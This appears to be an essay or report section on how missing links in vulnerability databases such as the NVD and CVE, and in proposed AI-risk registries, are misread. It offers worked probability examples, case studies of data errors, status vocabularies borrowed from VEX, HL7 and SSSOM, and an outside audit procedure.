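If a small team can record only a few dozen test results a month, many of the links in its registry will stay empty for years. People will use the registry anyway, and someone who looks up a technique and finds no mitigation listed will usually have to guess why.

### Six meanings of a blank

A blank is a place in a record where a link could stand and none does. It can have at least six explanations:

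| Why the field is blank | Example | Does the missing thing exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has examined the entry | A new attack on agents is waiting in the queue | Unknown |
| Somebody examined it and found nothing | Two reviewers searched for a defence against a jailbreak without success | Probably not |
| The link does not apply | The drifting benefits model had no attacker, so it has no attack technique | No, and it doesn't need to |
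| Somebody withheld the information | A developer is keeping an attack method secret until other companies have fixed their models | Yes |
| The link got lost in an export | The registry's website shows a mitigation, but its download file leaves it out | Yes |
| The target catalogue has no such entry | In mid-2025, ATLAS had no technique for adversarial fine-tuning | Yes, but there is nothing to link to |

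A reader who knew that nobody had checked the entry for defences would look elsewhere for one, while a reader who knew that two reviewers had checked and found none might decide not to deploy the system.

Data lost in export is easy to overlook because the rest of the record looks complete. CVE records have an optional credits field, which names whoever found or reported the flaw. GitHub collects these names, asks the reporters to accept the credit, and displays it on its own advisory page. Syed (*Never Emitted*, 2026) examined 238 CVE records that GitHub had issued for flaws with a publicly credited reporter. All 238 had a severity score and a weakness type, which are also optional, but none had a credit. All 302 GitHub files that Syed checked in OSV, another common format, also omitted the credits. A GitHub employee explained in 2023 that adding credits to those files would have made the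 project two to three times as much work.

An empty credits field could mean that no outsider was involved, that the reporter declined credit, or that nobody recorded the reporter. In GitHub's records, an empty field is not evidence for any of these. Whether the field is filled also depends heavily on who issued the record. Among 4,889 records from the summer of 2026, 47% had credits. All 342 records from the WordPress security firm WPScan had them, but none of Microsoft's 438 did. Credits in a CVE record do not carry over to the NVD, whose format has no field for them. Syed traced 43 credited records to the NVD and found that none had kept the credit.

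Readers can also create blanks themselves. Syed's program at first found only 21 of those 43 records in the NVD because it sent requests faster than the NVD allows. It found all 43 once it slowed down. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) had a similar problem with GitHub's data in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software*. The data indicated that 32.9% of the advisories with a CVE number were missing from the NVD, but when the researchers checked the NVD itself, they found that 0.8% were missing.

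Heaton (2026) made such a mistake in *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, an analysis for the British consultancy Steelwise. Heaton originally reported that 141 flaws known to be exploited had no severity score and that 36.8% of records from 2023 were still unscored, and blamed the public databases. Steelwise's own software had silently failed to store about 180,000 NVD records. In an October correction, Heaton explained that all 141 flaws had scores and that the figure for 2023 was 8.3%.

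### Closed-world and open-world readings

There are two standard ways to interpret what a database leaves out. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that is not in the database is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) expresses the closed-world assumption in symbols:

s ∉ K ⇒ s ∉ Kⁱ

Here s is a statement, K is the actual database, and Kⁱ is an ideal database containing every true statement. Under the open-world assumption, a statement missing from K might or might not be in Kⁱ.

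The closed-world assumption, that anything not listed does not exist, works badly for a catalogue of defences because people are still discovering defences and curators are still recording them. It works well for a railway timetable, where the absence of a 3 a.m. train from the list means that no train runs then.

Most software applies the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false. If someone asks a database for every technique without a mitigation, an ordinary query returns every technique without a recorded one. In the logic languages Prolog and Datalog, treating a statement as false because the program could not prove it is called "negation as failure". *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) points out that ordinary mathematical logic is open-world, but that some extensions of RDF, a common format for linked data, seem to require the closed-world assumption.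 A registry's staff could therefore publish data under one assumption while a user's program applies the other.

A hurried reader probably concludes from a missing link that no mitigation exists, much as the query does. A page that displays "0 mitigations" makes this conclusion more likely than an empty field would, because a zero suggests that someone looked for mitigations and found none.

A compromise is to treat some parts of a database as closed and others as open. One version, the partial completeness assumption, treats a list as complete if it has at least one item and as unknown if it has none. This makes sense for a person's place of birth, since nobody has two, but less sense for mitigations, because a curator may have recorded one and stopped there.

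### How many blanks are real gaps

Suppose a registry lists 100 techniques, of which 70 have a defence and 30 don't. Curators have examined 40% of each group and found every defence that exists for the techniques they examined. They have therefore recorded defences for 28 of the 70 techniques that have one, leaving the other 42 blank. The 30 techniques without a defence are also blank, so only 30 of the 72 blanks (42%) are real gaps.

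In general, if u is the share of techniques without a defence and e is the share that curators have examined:

P(no defence | blank) = u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − e))

| Share examined | Techniques with a blank | Blanks that are real gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30% |
| 20% | 86 | 35% |
| 40% | 72 | 42% |
| 60% | 58 | 52% |
| 80% | 44 | 68% |
| 90% | 37 | 81% |
| 100% | 30 | 100% |

Curators have to examine about 57% of the techniques before a blank is more likely than not to be a real gap, and about 95% before nine in ten blanks are real gaps. Few registries are likely to get that far while new techniques keep appearing.

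Curators have examined 12 of the 72 blanks, and all 12 are real gaps. Of the 60 they have not examined, 18 (30%) lack a defence. That is the same share as for all techniques, so an unexamined blank is no evidence about whether a technique has a defence. Somebody who knew which techniques curators had examined could also correctly estimate that 70% of all techniques have a defence, since 28 of the 40 examined do. A closed-world reader who sees only the 28 links would put the figure at 28%.

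Real curators overlook some of the defences that exist. If they overlook a fifth, the number of blanks rises to about 78, of which 39% are real gaps. Even among the techniques they have checked without finding a defence, only about 68% really lack one.

### When curators examine some entries first

The calculation assumes that curators examine every kind of technique equally often, which is unlikely if they set priorities. Suppose 50 of the 100 techniques are severe and 50 are mild, and 15 in each group have no defence. Curators examine 80% of the severe techniques and 20% of the mild ones.

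| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques without a defence | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Techniques with a blank | 22 of 50 (44%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Blanks that are real gaps | 15 of 22 (68%) | 15 of 43 (35%) |

As with the severe and mild hazards discussed earlier, the difference in blanks comes entirely from the curators' priorities. Because of those priorities, a blank for a severe technique is much stronger evidence of a real gap than a blank for a mild one, and can deserve more worry even when both appear on the same page.

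NIST enriches NVD records by priority. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* reports that the criteria favour software that the US federal government uses and certain kinds of critical software, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools. A blank in the record of a school's timetabling program therefore probably means that no NIST analyst has analysed that record. The NVD received 15,069 records in September 2026 and analysed 5,047, according to CrowdSec's *Pre-NVD Detection* (2026), which quotes the NVD's dashboard.

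NIST had already given up on enriching many older records, which it marked "Deferred". *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 94,568 deferred records among 332,207 and warns that the flaws they describe may still be dangerous or exploited.

### Flaws that drop out of scanner results

If a record has no product name, a scanner can't match it to the installed software, so the scanner leaves the flaw out of its report. The user sees a shorter list, with no sign that anything is missing.

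*VulCPE* (2025) found at least one valid product name in 229,023 of 244,819 NVD records (93.55%) up to August 2024. A scanner that relied only on NIST's product names would miss the other 15,796. New records are more likely to lack a valid name. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which expanded in June 2026. Of the Glasswing-related flaws published after the expansion, 71% had product names in the NVD on 10 September and 93% on 28 October. A company that scanned its computers only in September could have missed more than a quarter of these flaws.

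A search can also miss a flaw when both sides have a name but the names differ. For example, a computer may list the program WinRAR under the company "win.rar GmbH", while the official dictionary of product names lists it under "rarlab". *Improving Discovery of Known Software Vulnerability For Enhanced Cybersecurity* (2024) uses approximate matching to connect such names, but a strict threshold misses real matches and a loose one produces false ones. Neither threshold helps if the dictionary has no entry for the product.

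Severity filters cause similar losses. Many organisations patch flaws that score 7 or above, so their filters miss any flaw without a score. When Heaton checked in October 2026, 44% of that year's records had no score, compared with 10% for 2025. The filter therefore works worst for new flaws, which are the ones people most need to make decisions about.

Developers of open-source software may get no alert about a vulnerable package their project depends on, because GitHub sends alerts only after its staff have reviewed the advisory. In September 2023, Ayala and colleagues counted 14,588 reviewed advisories and 197,609 unreviewed ones, and at least 63,852 of the unreviewed ones had a CVE number. They also found 47 flaws with CVE numbers that were missing from the NVD, and so from databases that rely on it. When they told MITRE, 12 appeared in the NVD immediately. Most of the unreviewed advisories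 probably don't affect any particular project, but its developers can't tell from the lack of an alert whether any do.

None of these studies observed people misreading an empty link. But if a scanner or filter uses the closed-world assumption, treating any link that isn't recorded as nonexistent, its output will contain the same error however carefully users read it.

### Missing scores counted as agreement

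When a CNA has scored a flaw and NIST hasn't, a user may take the blank to mean that NIST accepted the CNA's score. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) tested how much this assumption matters, using 191,009 CVE records up to January 2025. It compared the CNA's and NIST's choices on the eight judgements, or metrics, that make up a CVSS score.

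NIST and a CNA had both scored 44,180 of the flaws. Among these, 194 of 266 CNAs (73%) disagreed with NIST on a median of at least one metric. The researchers then added 27,942 flaws that only the CNA had scored and counted each as perfect agreement, which lowered the share to 139 of 288 CNAs (48%).

NIST's analysts told the researchers that people may take a lone CNA score as agreed if the record is marked "Analyzed". The calculation includes records with a lone CNA score whatever their status, on the grounds that most users don't check the status. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate agreement.

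Using the median makes the effect stronger. Suppose a CNA issues 100 records, and NIST scores 40 of them and disagrees every time. The other 60 count as zero disagreement, so the median is zero. If NIST scores fewer than half of a CNA's records, the CNA will appear to agree with NIST, however much the two differ on the records NIST did score.

Zhang and colleagues calculated that only 27 of 174 CNAs (16%) had a median disagreement of at least one metric between February 2025 and March 2026. They conclude that scoring has become more consistent, possibly because descriptions have improved. That may be true, but the figure again counts missing scores as agreement, so it would also have fallen if NIST had scored a smaller share of the records. In April 2026 NIST stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a score, so measured disagreement could fall almost to zero even if nobody's judgement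 changes.

The difference can be large, as with VulnCheck, which is also a CNA. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) appears to compare only 40 of VulnCheck's 4,631 records, with agreement on 261 of 320 metrics (81.6%). Counting the other 4,591 records as perfect agreement would raise the agreement rate to 99.8%.

An AI registry would have the same problem if a developer proposed a link and the registry's staff did not respond. Readers might assume the staff had approved the link when nobody had looked at it.

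### Exploited flaws that look safe or missing

When the NVD's enrichment almost stopped in February 2024, even some flaws under active attack went unanalysed. In *The Real Danger Lurking in the NVD Backlog*, a VulnCheck report from that May, Garrity counted 12,720 new records since 12 February, of which the NVD had not analysed 11,885 (93%). It had also not analysed 30 (51%) of 59 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. That share was lower probably because analysts tried to deal with exploited flaws first, but someone filtering by the data NIST adds to records could still have missed half of them.

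Infosecurity Magazine reported this as a majority of exploited flaws being "missing from" the NVD. The flaws had records there, but the records lacked analysis. A reader who took the report literally might have concluded that looking up the CVE number was pointless, although the description and references were available.

Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete. Heaton found that only 626 of 54,012 flaws with a critical score (1.2%) were in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and wrote that the rest had been "used against nobody". That is a closed-world reading, which treats any flaw missing from the catalogue as unexploited, but every figure is a minimum, according to the article's own notes. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) combined several catalogues with reports of attacks and found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 flaws by 3 November, while CISA's catalogue had 1,766.

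Some of the additional evidence is weaker, such as Telegram posts classified by a language model. But even if there were twice as many exploited critical flaws as Heaton counted, they would make up only about 2.3% of the total. Heaton's practical advice not to treat every critical score as an emergency therefore still holds, but the claim that 99% are never exploited does not.

### Counting links

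An entry with a few links can be more misleading than one with none, because the list looks complete. Wunder and colleagues, whose survey of NVD users appears below, cite earlier research by Dong and colleagues that found affected versions missing from the records of some particularly critical flaws. A user with one of the missing versions would not find it listed and would conclude that they were safe.

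Ranking entries by their number of links can also mislead, because that number depends on how many real links exist, how long the entry has been in the registry and how much time curators have spent on it. Suppose curators have compared prompt injection with 400 hazards and found 24 links (6%), but have compared a newer technique, poisoning an agent's memory, with only 50 hazards and found five (10%).

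| Technique | Hazards compared | Links found | Links per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 400 | 24 | 6 |
| Memory poisoning | 50 | 5 | 10 |

Prompt injection looks almost five times as important as memory poisoning if readers count links. Memory poisoning comes first by rate, although with so few comparisons its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Readers can't yet tell from the registry which technique is relevant to more hazards. Even a precise rate would measure how widely a technique applies rather than how much harm it does, and one link to a catastrophic hazard could matter more than 20 links to minor ones.

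A high number of mitigations isn't clearly good or bad. An attack technique with ten mitigations may be well defended against, or people may have kept proposing new ones because none works.

Some formal methods for ranking risks have a similar weakness. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 82 studies and sets out a general model for scoring the parts of a system. One term in the score adds up the impacts of all the flaws in a part. Suppose two parts each contain 20 equally serious flaws, and researchers have found 15 in one and five in the other. If the sum includes only known flaws, it is three times as high for the first part, even though the second has more undiscovered flaws, which nobody can patch.

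Link counts partly reflect danger, because researchers and curators tend to study attacks that worry them. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* proposes ranking flaws openly by attention, measured by the activity around them on GitHub. This is more honest than presenting a link count as a measure of risk, since users at least know they are looking at popularity.

### False alarms and false reassurance

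A missing link to an attack makes a system look safer than it is, as with the flaws that drop out of scanner results, while a missing link to a defence makes it look more dangerous.

Readers who take a blank to mean that no defence exists can also waste money. If a research funder treated the 72 blanks in the worked example as unsolved problems and paid for one project on each, 42 of the projects would be for techniques that already had a defence. A company might also reject a useful AI system because the registry listed no way to protect it.

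Analysts can cause false alarms by assuming the worst case where information is missing. NIST's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to do this when a flaw's description lacks important details. The precaution is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether the resulting high score comes from strong evidence of danger or from a vague description.

Treating every blank as unknown is also a mistake, because it discards what curators have learned. In the example, they had established that 12 techniques had no defence, and those techniques most need new research.

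### Training a model on the gaps

A model that learns from a registry's links can learn the curators' habits along with the facts. If a program treats every blank as an example of "no link", the chance that it sees a link for a given technique is:

P(recorded link) = P(real link) × P(examined)

In the example with priorities, 70% of both severe and mild techniques have a defence, but curators examined 80% of the severe ones and 20% of the mild ones. The registry therefore records a defence for 56% of severe techniques and 14% of mild ones. A model trained on these data would learn that severe techniques are four times as likely to have a defence. If reviewers then used its suggestions to decide where to look, they would find more defences for severe techniques and the imbalance would grow. Testing the model on the same registry would not reveal the problem, because correct predictions of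 unrecorded links would be marked wrong.

If curators had examined both groups equally, the model would underestimate every probability by the same factor but would still rank the techniques in the right order.

Leaving out the blanks avoids these false examples but narrows the data used to test a tool. The severity and weakness predictor by Dixit and colleagues used only NVD records that met its criteria, which were 85.9% of records from 2022, 90.7% from 2023 and 94.4% from 2024. Its accuracy was therefore measured on records that already had usable labels. Such a tool would be most useful for the records without them, which may be harder to label.

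Filling blanks with a model's predictions can also spread one organisation's scoring habits. Zhang and colleagues retrained an existing model that predicts CVSS metrics from descriptions, and tested it on each CNA's scores separately. On Wordfence's scores, its accuracy at predicting whether an attack needs the victim's help was about 40% lower than the original study had reported. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 papers that mentioned CVSS, all from leading security and software engineering conferences, and judged that differences between scoring organisations could substantially affect the results of 25.

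### Do expert users make these mistakes?

One reply is that professionals know the databases are incomplete and check elsewhere. The best evidence for this is *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (Wunder, Corona and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 71 regular NVD users. After collecting information about a flaw, 92% cross-checked it against other sources. Only about 4% relied on the NVD alone, and 86% also read security advisories. Most had run into problems with the NVD, including missing information, and only about 8% said they never had.

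This is good evidence that experienced users don't treat an NVD record as the whole truth. But the NVD was the main source for 47% of them, and about 20% said they adopted some of its information unchanged. Many used it to filter flaws, for example to see which of their own systems were affected. Users can cross-check a flaw only if they know it exists, so cross-checking helps little once a filter has removed the flaw.

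Cross-checking works only if the other source is independent. Syed notes that most scanners and downstream databases use the NVD's copy of a record. A user who checks three of them may find the same blank in each and take that as confirmation.

Even experienced analysts can misread blanks. Heaton analyses vulnerability data professionally but blamed the public databases for blanks in Steelwise's own copy. Heaton found and published the error, but by then the original claims had been online for two months.

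Wunder and colleagues did not test how people interpret an empty field. They recruited participants through Reddit, mailing lists and personal contacts, and say the sample is too small to represent all NVD users. Participants had worked in IT security for about 12 years on average, and nearly half were in Germany. AI registries may also attract policymakers, journalists and purchasing staff, who could be less likely to know how the entries were made or where else to look.

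A simple experiment could measure the effect. Researchers could show one group of practitioners a technique with an empty mitigation field and another group the same page with the words "not yet examined", then ask both groups whether a defence exists. With about 90 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if, for example, 50% of one group and 30% of the other would answer "no".

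## Recording why a link is missing

The person who leaves a field empty often knows why. If reviewers search for a defence against a jailbreak, find nothing and leave the field blank, the next reader can't tell that they searched. A registry can record the result of the search as a short status where the link would go. Several databases already do something similar, with mixed results.

### Statuses that other databases use

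The NVD gives each record a single status. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*, a record starts as "Received", may pass through "Awaiting Enrichment" and "Undergoing Enrichment", and ends up as "Enriched", or as "Modified After Enrichment" if somebody changes it later. "Rejected" marks records that the CVE Program has withdrawn, and "Not Scheduled" those that NIST has no current plan to enrich. A record could be "Not Scheduled" because the flaw is outside the NVD's scope or because NIST lacks the staff, so a reader can't tell whether it's worth waiting for enrichment.

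A single status also can't show why one field is blank. NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that the submitter has scored, so an "Enriched" record without a NIST score may be as NIST intended. NIST labels missing weakness types more clearly, using NVD-CWE-noinfo when there is too little information to choose a type and NVD-CWE-Other when the right type is not on its reduced list. Both labels go in the weakness-type field, so a program that only checks whether that field is empty will overstate how many flaws have been assigned a type.

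Vendors use the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) format to state whether a flaw in a component affects their own product. The status can be "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". A vendor that chooses "not affected" has to give a reason that others can check, for example that the product leaves out the vulnerable code. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot that would let suppliers add similar statements to CVE records. The same approach would suit AI products that share a model. The model's developer could record a jailbreak once, and each company that uses the model could add whether the jailbreak works on its own product.

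Health records have the most useful vocabulary for explaining why a list is empty. An empty list of allergies could mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked, and confusing the two could be fatal. In FHIR, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, an empty list can be recorded with a reason such as "nil known", "not asked" or "information withheld". HL7 specifies that "nil known" is a clinician's judgement after a reasonable investigation, and that software must not assume it when information is missing.

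SSSOM, the format for mappings between catalogues, has a placeholder called NoTermFound for a missing entry. SSSOM's *Class* page on this placeholder advises naming the catalogue where the search failed. That way, readers won't mistake a failure to find "attribute inference" in ATLAS for a failure to find it anywhere. SSSOM also allows a link to be negated, which is a much narrower claim than NoTermFound. For instance, rejecting a link between the Copilot flaw and "LLM Jailbreak" doesn't rule out any other technique.

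An AI registry could combine these vocabularies:

| Status | Closest existing term | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not examined | "Not asked" (HL7) | Look elsewhere |
| Under examination | "Under investigation" (VEX) | Check again later |
| Examined, none found | "Nil known" (HL7) | See where the reviewers searched, and treat it as a possible gap |
| Examined, too little information | NVD-CWE-noinfo | Look for more evidence |
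| Not applicable | "Not applicable" (HL7) | Stop looking for this kind of link |
| Withheld | "Masked" (HL7) | Ask the registry or the developer |
| No such entry in the catalogue | NVD-CWE-Other; NoTermFound (SSSOM) | Try another catalogue |

If the registry exports a link or a status for every field, an empty field is always an error, so links that disappear in an export don't need a status.

The only safe default for a missing link is "not examined". Syed checked 303 CVE records, and in 249 of them the field for how the flaw was discovered had the value "UNKNOWN". Many of those 249 cite an advisory that names who reported the flaw, so "UNKNOWN" there probably means that nobody filled in the field.

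### What "Deferred" has meant

Even a carefully defined status can mislead people once its meaning changes. On 2 April 2025, NIST announced that it would mark every CVE record published before 2018 as "Deferred". It explained that it did not plan to prioritise "updating NVD enrichment or initial NVD enrichment data" for these records (announcement reproduced in Gooding, 2025, *NVD Quietly Sweeps 100K+ CVEs Into a “Deferred” Black Hole*). The label therefore covered records that NIST had already enriched as well as any it had never enriched.

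Gooding took the Deferred status to mean that a record had no severity score, weakness type or product list. Wenzel, in *NIST’s New Deferred CVE Status*, took it to mean that NIST would stop updating the record, which was more accurate for most of them. On the first night, the number of deferred records rose from zero to exactly 20,000, while the numbers of records awaiting and undergoing analysis stayed the same. The 20,000 records therefore did not come from the analysis queue, which also weakens Gooding's argument that NIST was making its backlog look smaller.

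At the time, SC Media reported an estimate that more than 94,000 records were old enough to be deferred. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* counted 94,568 deferred records in February 2026, and these are almost certainly the same group. The paper describes them as not prioritised for enrichment, which matches NIST's definition at the time. NIST's next step suggests that most of them had been through enrichment, but a reader could easily conclude from the paper's description that none had.

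In April 2026, NIST announced that it would move all of these records to "Modified After Enrichment", a status for records it has already enriched. It also replaced the label "Deferred" with "Not Scheduled" and put its backlog under the new label. jericho.blog's *NVD Gives Up* (2026) shows the NVD's dashboard before and after the change. On 14 April, 94,546 records were deferred and 32,495 were awaiting analysis. A day later, 123,755 were not scheduled and 3,255 were awaiting enrichment. The queue had shrunk by 29,240 records, and "Not Scheduled" held 29,209 more than "Deferred" had. For a short time, "Not Scheduled" therefore combined old records, most of them enriched, with recent ones that had not been enriched.

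NIST then moved the old records out in batches. According to jericho.blog's *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (2026), "Not Scheduled" fell by between 18,800 and 20,000 records on each of three days in April, and was down to 46,788 by 7 May. The blog's author, though experienced, could not work out where the 76,967 records had gone. NIST had already announced where they would go, but the author had left "Modified After Enrichment" out of the comparison as irrelevant.

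| Period | Label on the website | Label in the API | Records it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to 14 April 2026 | Deferred | Deferred | About 94,500 records from before 2018 |
| 15 April 2026 | Not Scheduled | Deferred | The same records, plus about 29,200 from the backlog |
| After the batch moves | Not Scheduled | Deferred | Mainly the backlog and newer low-priority records |
| After the batch moves | Modified After Enrichment | Modified | The records from before 2018, and others that changed after enrichment |

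The third column could cause the most trouble, because programs download NVD data through an interface called an API, which still uses the old names. A program that counted "Deferred" records in February 2026 and again in June would have counted two mostly different groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* correctly reports that "Not scheduled" replaced "Deferred", but anyone who used that report to find the records deferred in 2025 would search the wrong category.

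A registry can avoid this by never giving an old status name a new meaning. It should also date its definitions and update every page that explains them. In June 2026, two months after NIST stopped trying to enrich every record, NVD's *CVE FAQs* still described the NVD's task as analysing each CVE.

### What two statuses add

In the earlier example of 100 techniques, readers see 72 identical blanks, of which 42% are real gaps. Two statuses separate them:

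| What the record shows | Techniques | Techniques without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a defence | 28 | 0 |
| Examined, none found | 12 | 12 (100%) |
| Not examined | 60 | 18 (30%) |

A technique marked "examined, none found" always lacks a defence. If a technique is marked "not examined", readers can only estimate the chance that it lacks one, using the share of examined techniques without a defence. Here that share is 30% (12 of 40), which readers can calculate only if the registry publishes its counts. The estimate will be too low if curators started with techniques that are easy to defend against.

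Real curators miss some defences. If u is the share of techniques without a defence and m is the share of existing defences that curators miss, then:

P(no defence | examined, none found) = u / (u + (1 − u)m)

| Existing defences missed | Techniques marked "none found" | Of these, really without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 100% |
| 5% | 13 | 90% |
| 10% | 15 | 81% |
| 20% | 18 | 68% |
| 50% | 26 | 46% |

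The formula doesn't include the share of techniques that curators have examined, so examining more of them just as carelessly would not make the "none found" status more reliable. A second search of the techniques with that status would make it more reliable. If each search takes half an hour and misses a fifth of defences, the first round takes 20 hours for 40 techniques and leaves about 18 marked "none found". A second reviewer needs only nine more hours to recheck those 18, and the status would then be right about 91% of the time. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers tended to miss the same papers, such as those in Chinese.

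### A minimal link record

Every link needs seven fields: its status, the kind of link, its source, who checked it, when they checked it, the version of the catalogue and the level of evidence. The table fills in these fields for the Copilot flaw and the drifting benefits model. The reviewers and dates are invented.

| Field | Copilot flaw: technique | Copilot flaw: specific cause | Benefits model: technique | Benefits model: mitigation |
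|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of link | Enables | Weakness type | Enables | Detects the problem |
| Target | LLM Prompt Injection | None | None | Monthly check of a sample of refusals |
| Status | Accepted | Examined, too little information | Not applicable | Accepted |
| Source | Microsoft's description | Microsoft's description; no public patch | The agency's account of the drift | The agency's failure path |
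| Checked by | Reviewer A | Reviewers A and B | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| Date checked | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Catalogue version | ATLAS release used | CWE 5.0 | ATLAS release used | None; the agency's own measure |
| Evidence level | Vendor's statement | None | Not needed | Proposed |

In the last column, "accepted" and "proposed" can both apply because a person has agreed that checking refusals is relevant to the drift, but nobody has tested how many wrongful refusals the check would catch. In the second column, the Copilot flaw still has its general label, CWE-74, and the status "too little information" applies only to the specific mistake behind it. If Microsoft published more details, staff could find this record by searching for that status.

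Each status applies to one kind of link, so one record can have several statuses. For example, PromptRiskDB shows zero techniques and zero mitigations for the passage about causes. Its technique links and mitigation links could both be marked "not applicable".

### Checking the dates

A date shows how old a search is only if the date is right. Gooding (2026), in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*, reports that the errors came from an old system, which MITRE plans to retire in 2027. The CVE Program had already corrected wrong dates in about 27,000 records in September 2024. An error of a few hours would hardly affect a yearly count, but it could spoil a measurement of how quickly the NVD copies new records.

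People can also misread a correct date. In 2022, a security blog claimed that Adobe had known about a flaw since at least 27 January, because the flaw's CVE number was created that day. jericho.blog's *CVE ID Created Date != Much of Anything* (2022) explains that MITRE used to create numbers in bulk for organisations to use during the year, so a number could exist for almost a year before anyone assigned it to a flaw.

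The date a record was last changed is a poor guide to whether anyone has checked it. In January 2026, the CVE Board (2026) discussed a plan to standardise the format of dates in old CVE records. Its members expected this to make many records appear modified, even though their meaning would not change. A registry should therefore store the date of the last check separately from the date of the last change, and only a person who has looked at the link should be able to update the check date.

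Some errors are easy for a program to find, such as a check dated before the link existed or hundreds of checks recorded in the same second. Comparing the registry's dates with those in an independent archive can reveal others, such as an entry that was public in March according to one source but not published until May according to the other.

### What the statuses cost

The extra work per record is modest. Software can fill in the reviewer, the date and the catalogue version, and set new fields to "not examined". If the remaining fields take 20 seconds per link, filling them in for 1,000 links takes under six hours. The searches take far longer, but a registry needs those anyway.

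Statuses that nobody updates are a bigger problem. Gooding noted in 2025 that some NVD records had been "Undergoing Analysis" for over a year, although that label suggests that somebody is working on them. "Examined, none found" also becomes less reliable with time. If a fifth of undefended techniques gained a defence each year, only 64% of the labels that were correct when assigned would still be correct two years later. A registry could give such statuses an expiry date, after which the page automatically displays "last searched in December 2026; due for review". This notice takes no staff time and remains accurate even if the review never happens.

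Readers may also take "none found" to mean "none exists". It would probably help to write a fuller sentence, such as "Two reviewers searched ATLAS and 40 papers on 1 December 2026 and found no tested defence." Readers can then see how limited the search was, and anyone who knows of a paper it missed can send it in. It is uncertain whether the fuller sentence would change what hurried readers conclude.

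The harder objection is that a list of techniques with no known defence shows attackers where to concentrate. But the techniques in a public registry are already public, and skilled attackers can test defences themselves. Defenders and research funders have few other ways to find the gaps. For well-known techniques, publishing the status seems worth the risk.

For a new attack that few people know about, the registry should delay the whole entry until developers have had time to respond. Publishing the entry with only the defence marked "withheld" could reveal that there is no defence. If staff withheld information only in such cases, attackers would soon learn to read "withheld" as "undefended". HL7 gives a similar warning about its code for masked data, because using the code reveals that the information exists.

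### An audit that an outsider can run

Anyone can check a registry's statuses if its data are public. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* describes a short script that was run in January 2026 on all 40,480 CVE records for 2025. It found 1,648 rejected records, of which 1,545 had never been published. Someone who read "rejected" as "published and later withdrawn" would have overestimated the number of withdrawn records by a factor of about 16.

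An audit of an AI registry could take these steps:

1. Download the data in every format the registry offers, and save a dated copy. Send requests slowly and log every failure, so that failed requests don't look like missing records. Compare 20 entries with their web pages to find links that were lost in the export.
2. Count how often each status occurs, including blanks, and compare the list with the registry's published definitions. If nearly every record has the same status, find out whether software sets it by default.
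3. Draw 30 random entries marked "examined, none found" and spend half an hour looking for a defence for each. If there is no such status, use blanks. The share with a defence is a minimum, because the auditor will miss some too. Even if the auditor finds none, the true share could be as high as about 10%.
4. Draw 30 random links and open their sources. Check that each source supports the link, that the number and name of the target match, and that the target still exists in the current catalogue.
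5. Look for impossible dates, and compare the registry with an archived copy from a year earlier. Count how many entries that were "not examined" or "under examination" then have the same status now.
6. Send the errors to the registry, then publish the results with the saved data and any scripts, so that somebody else can repeat the audit a year later.
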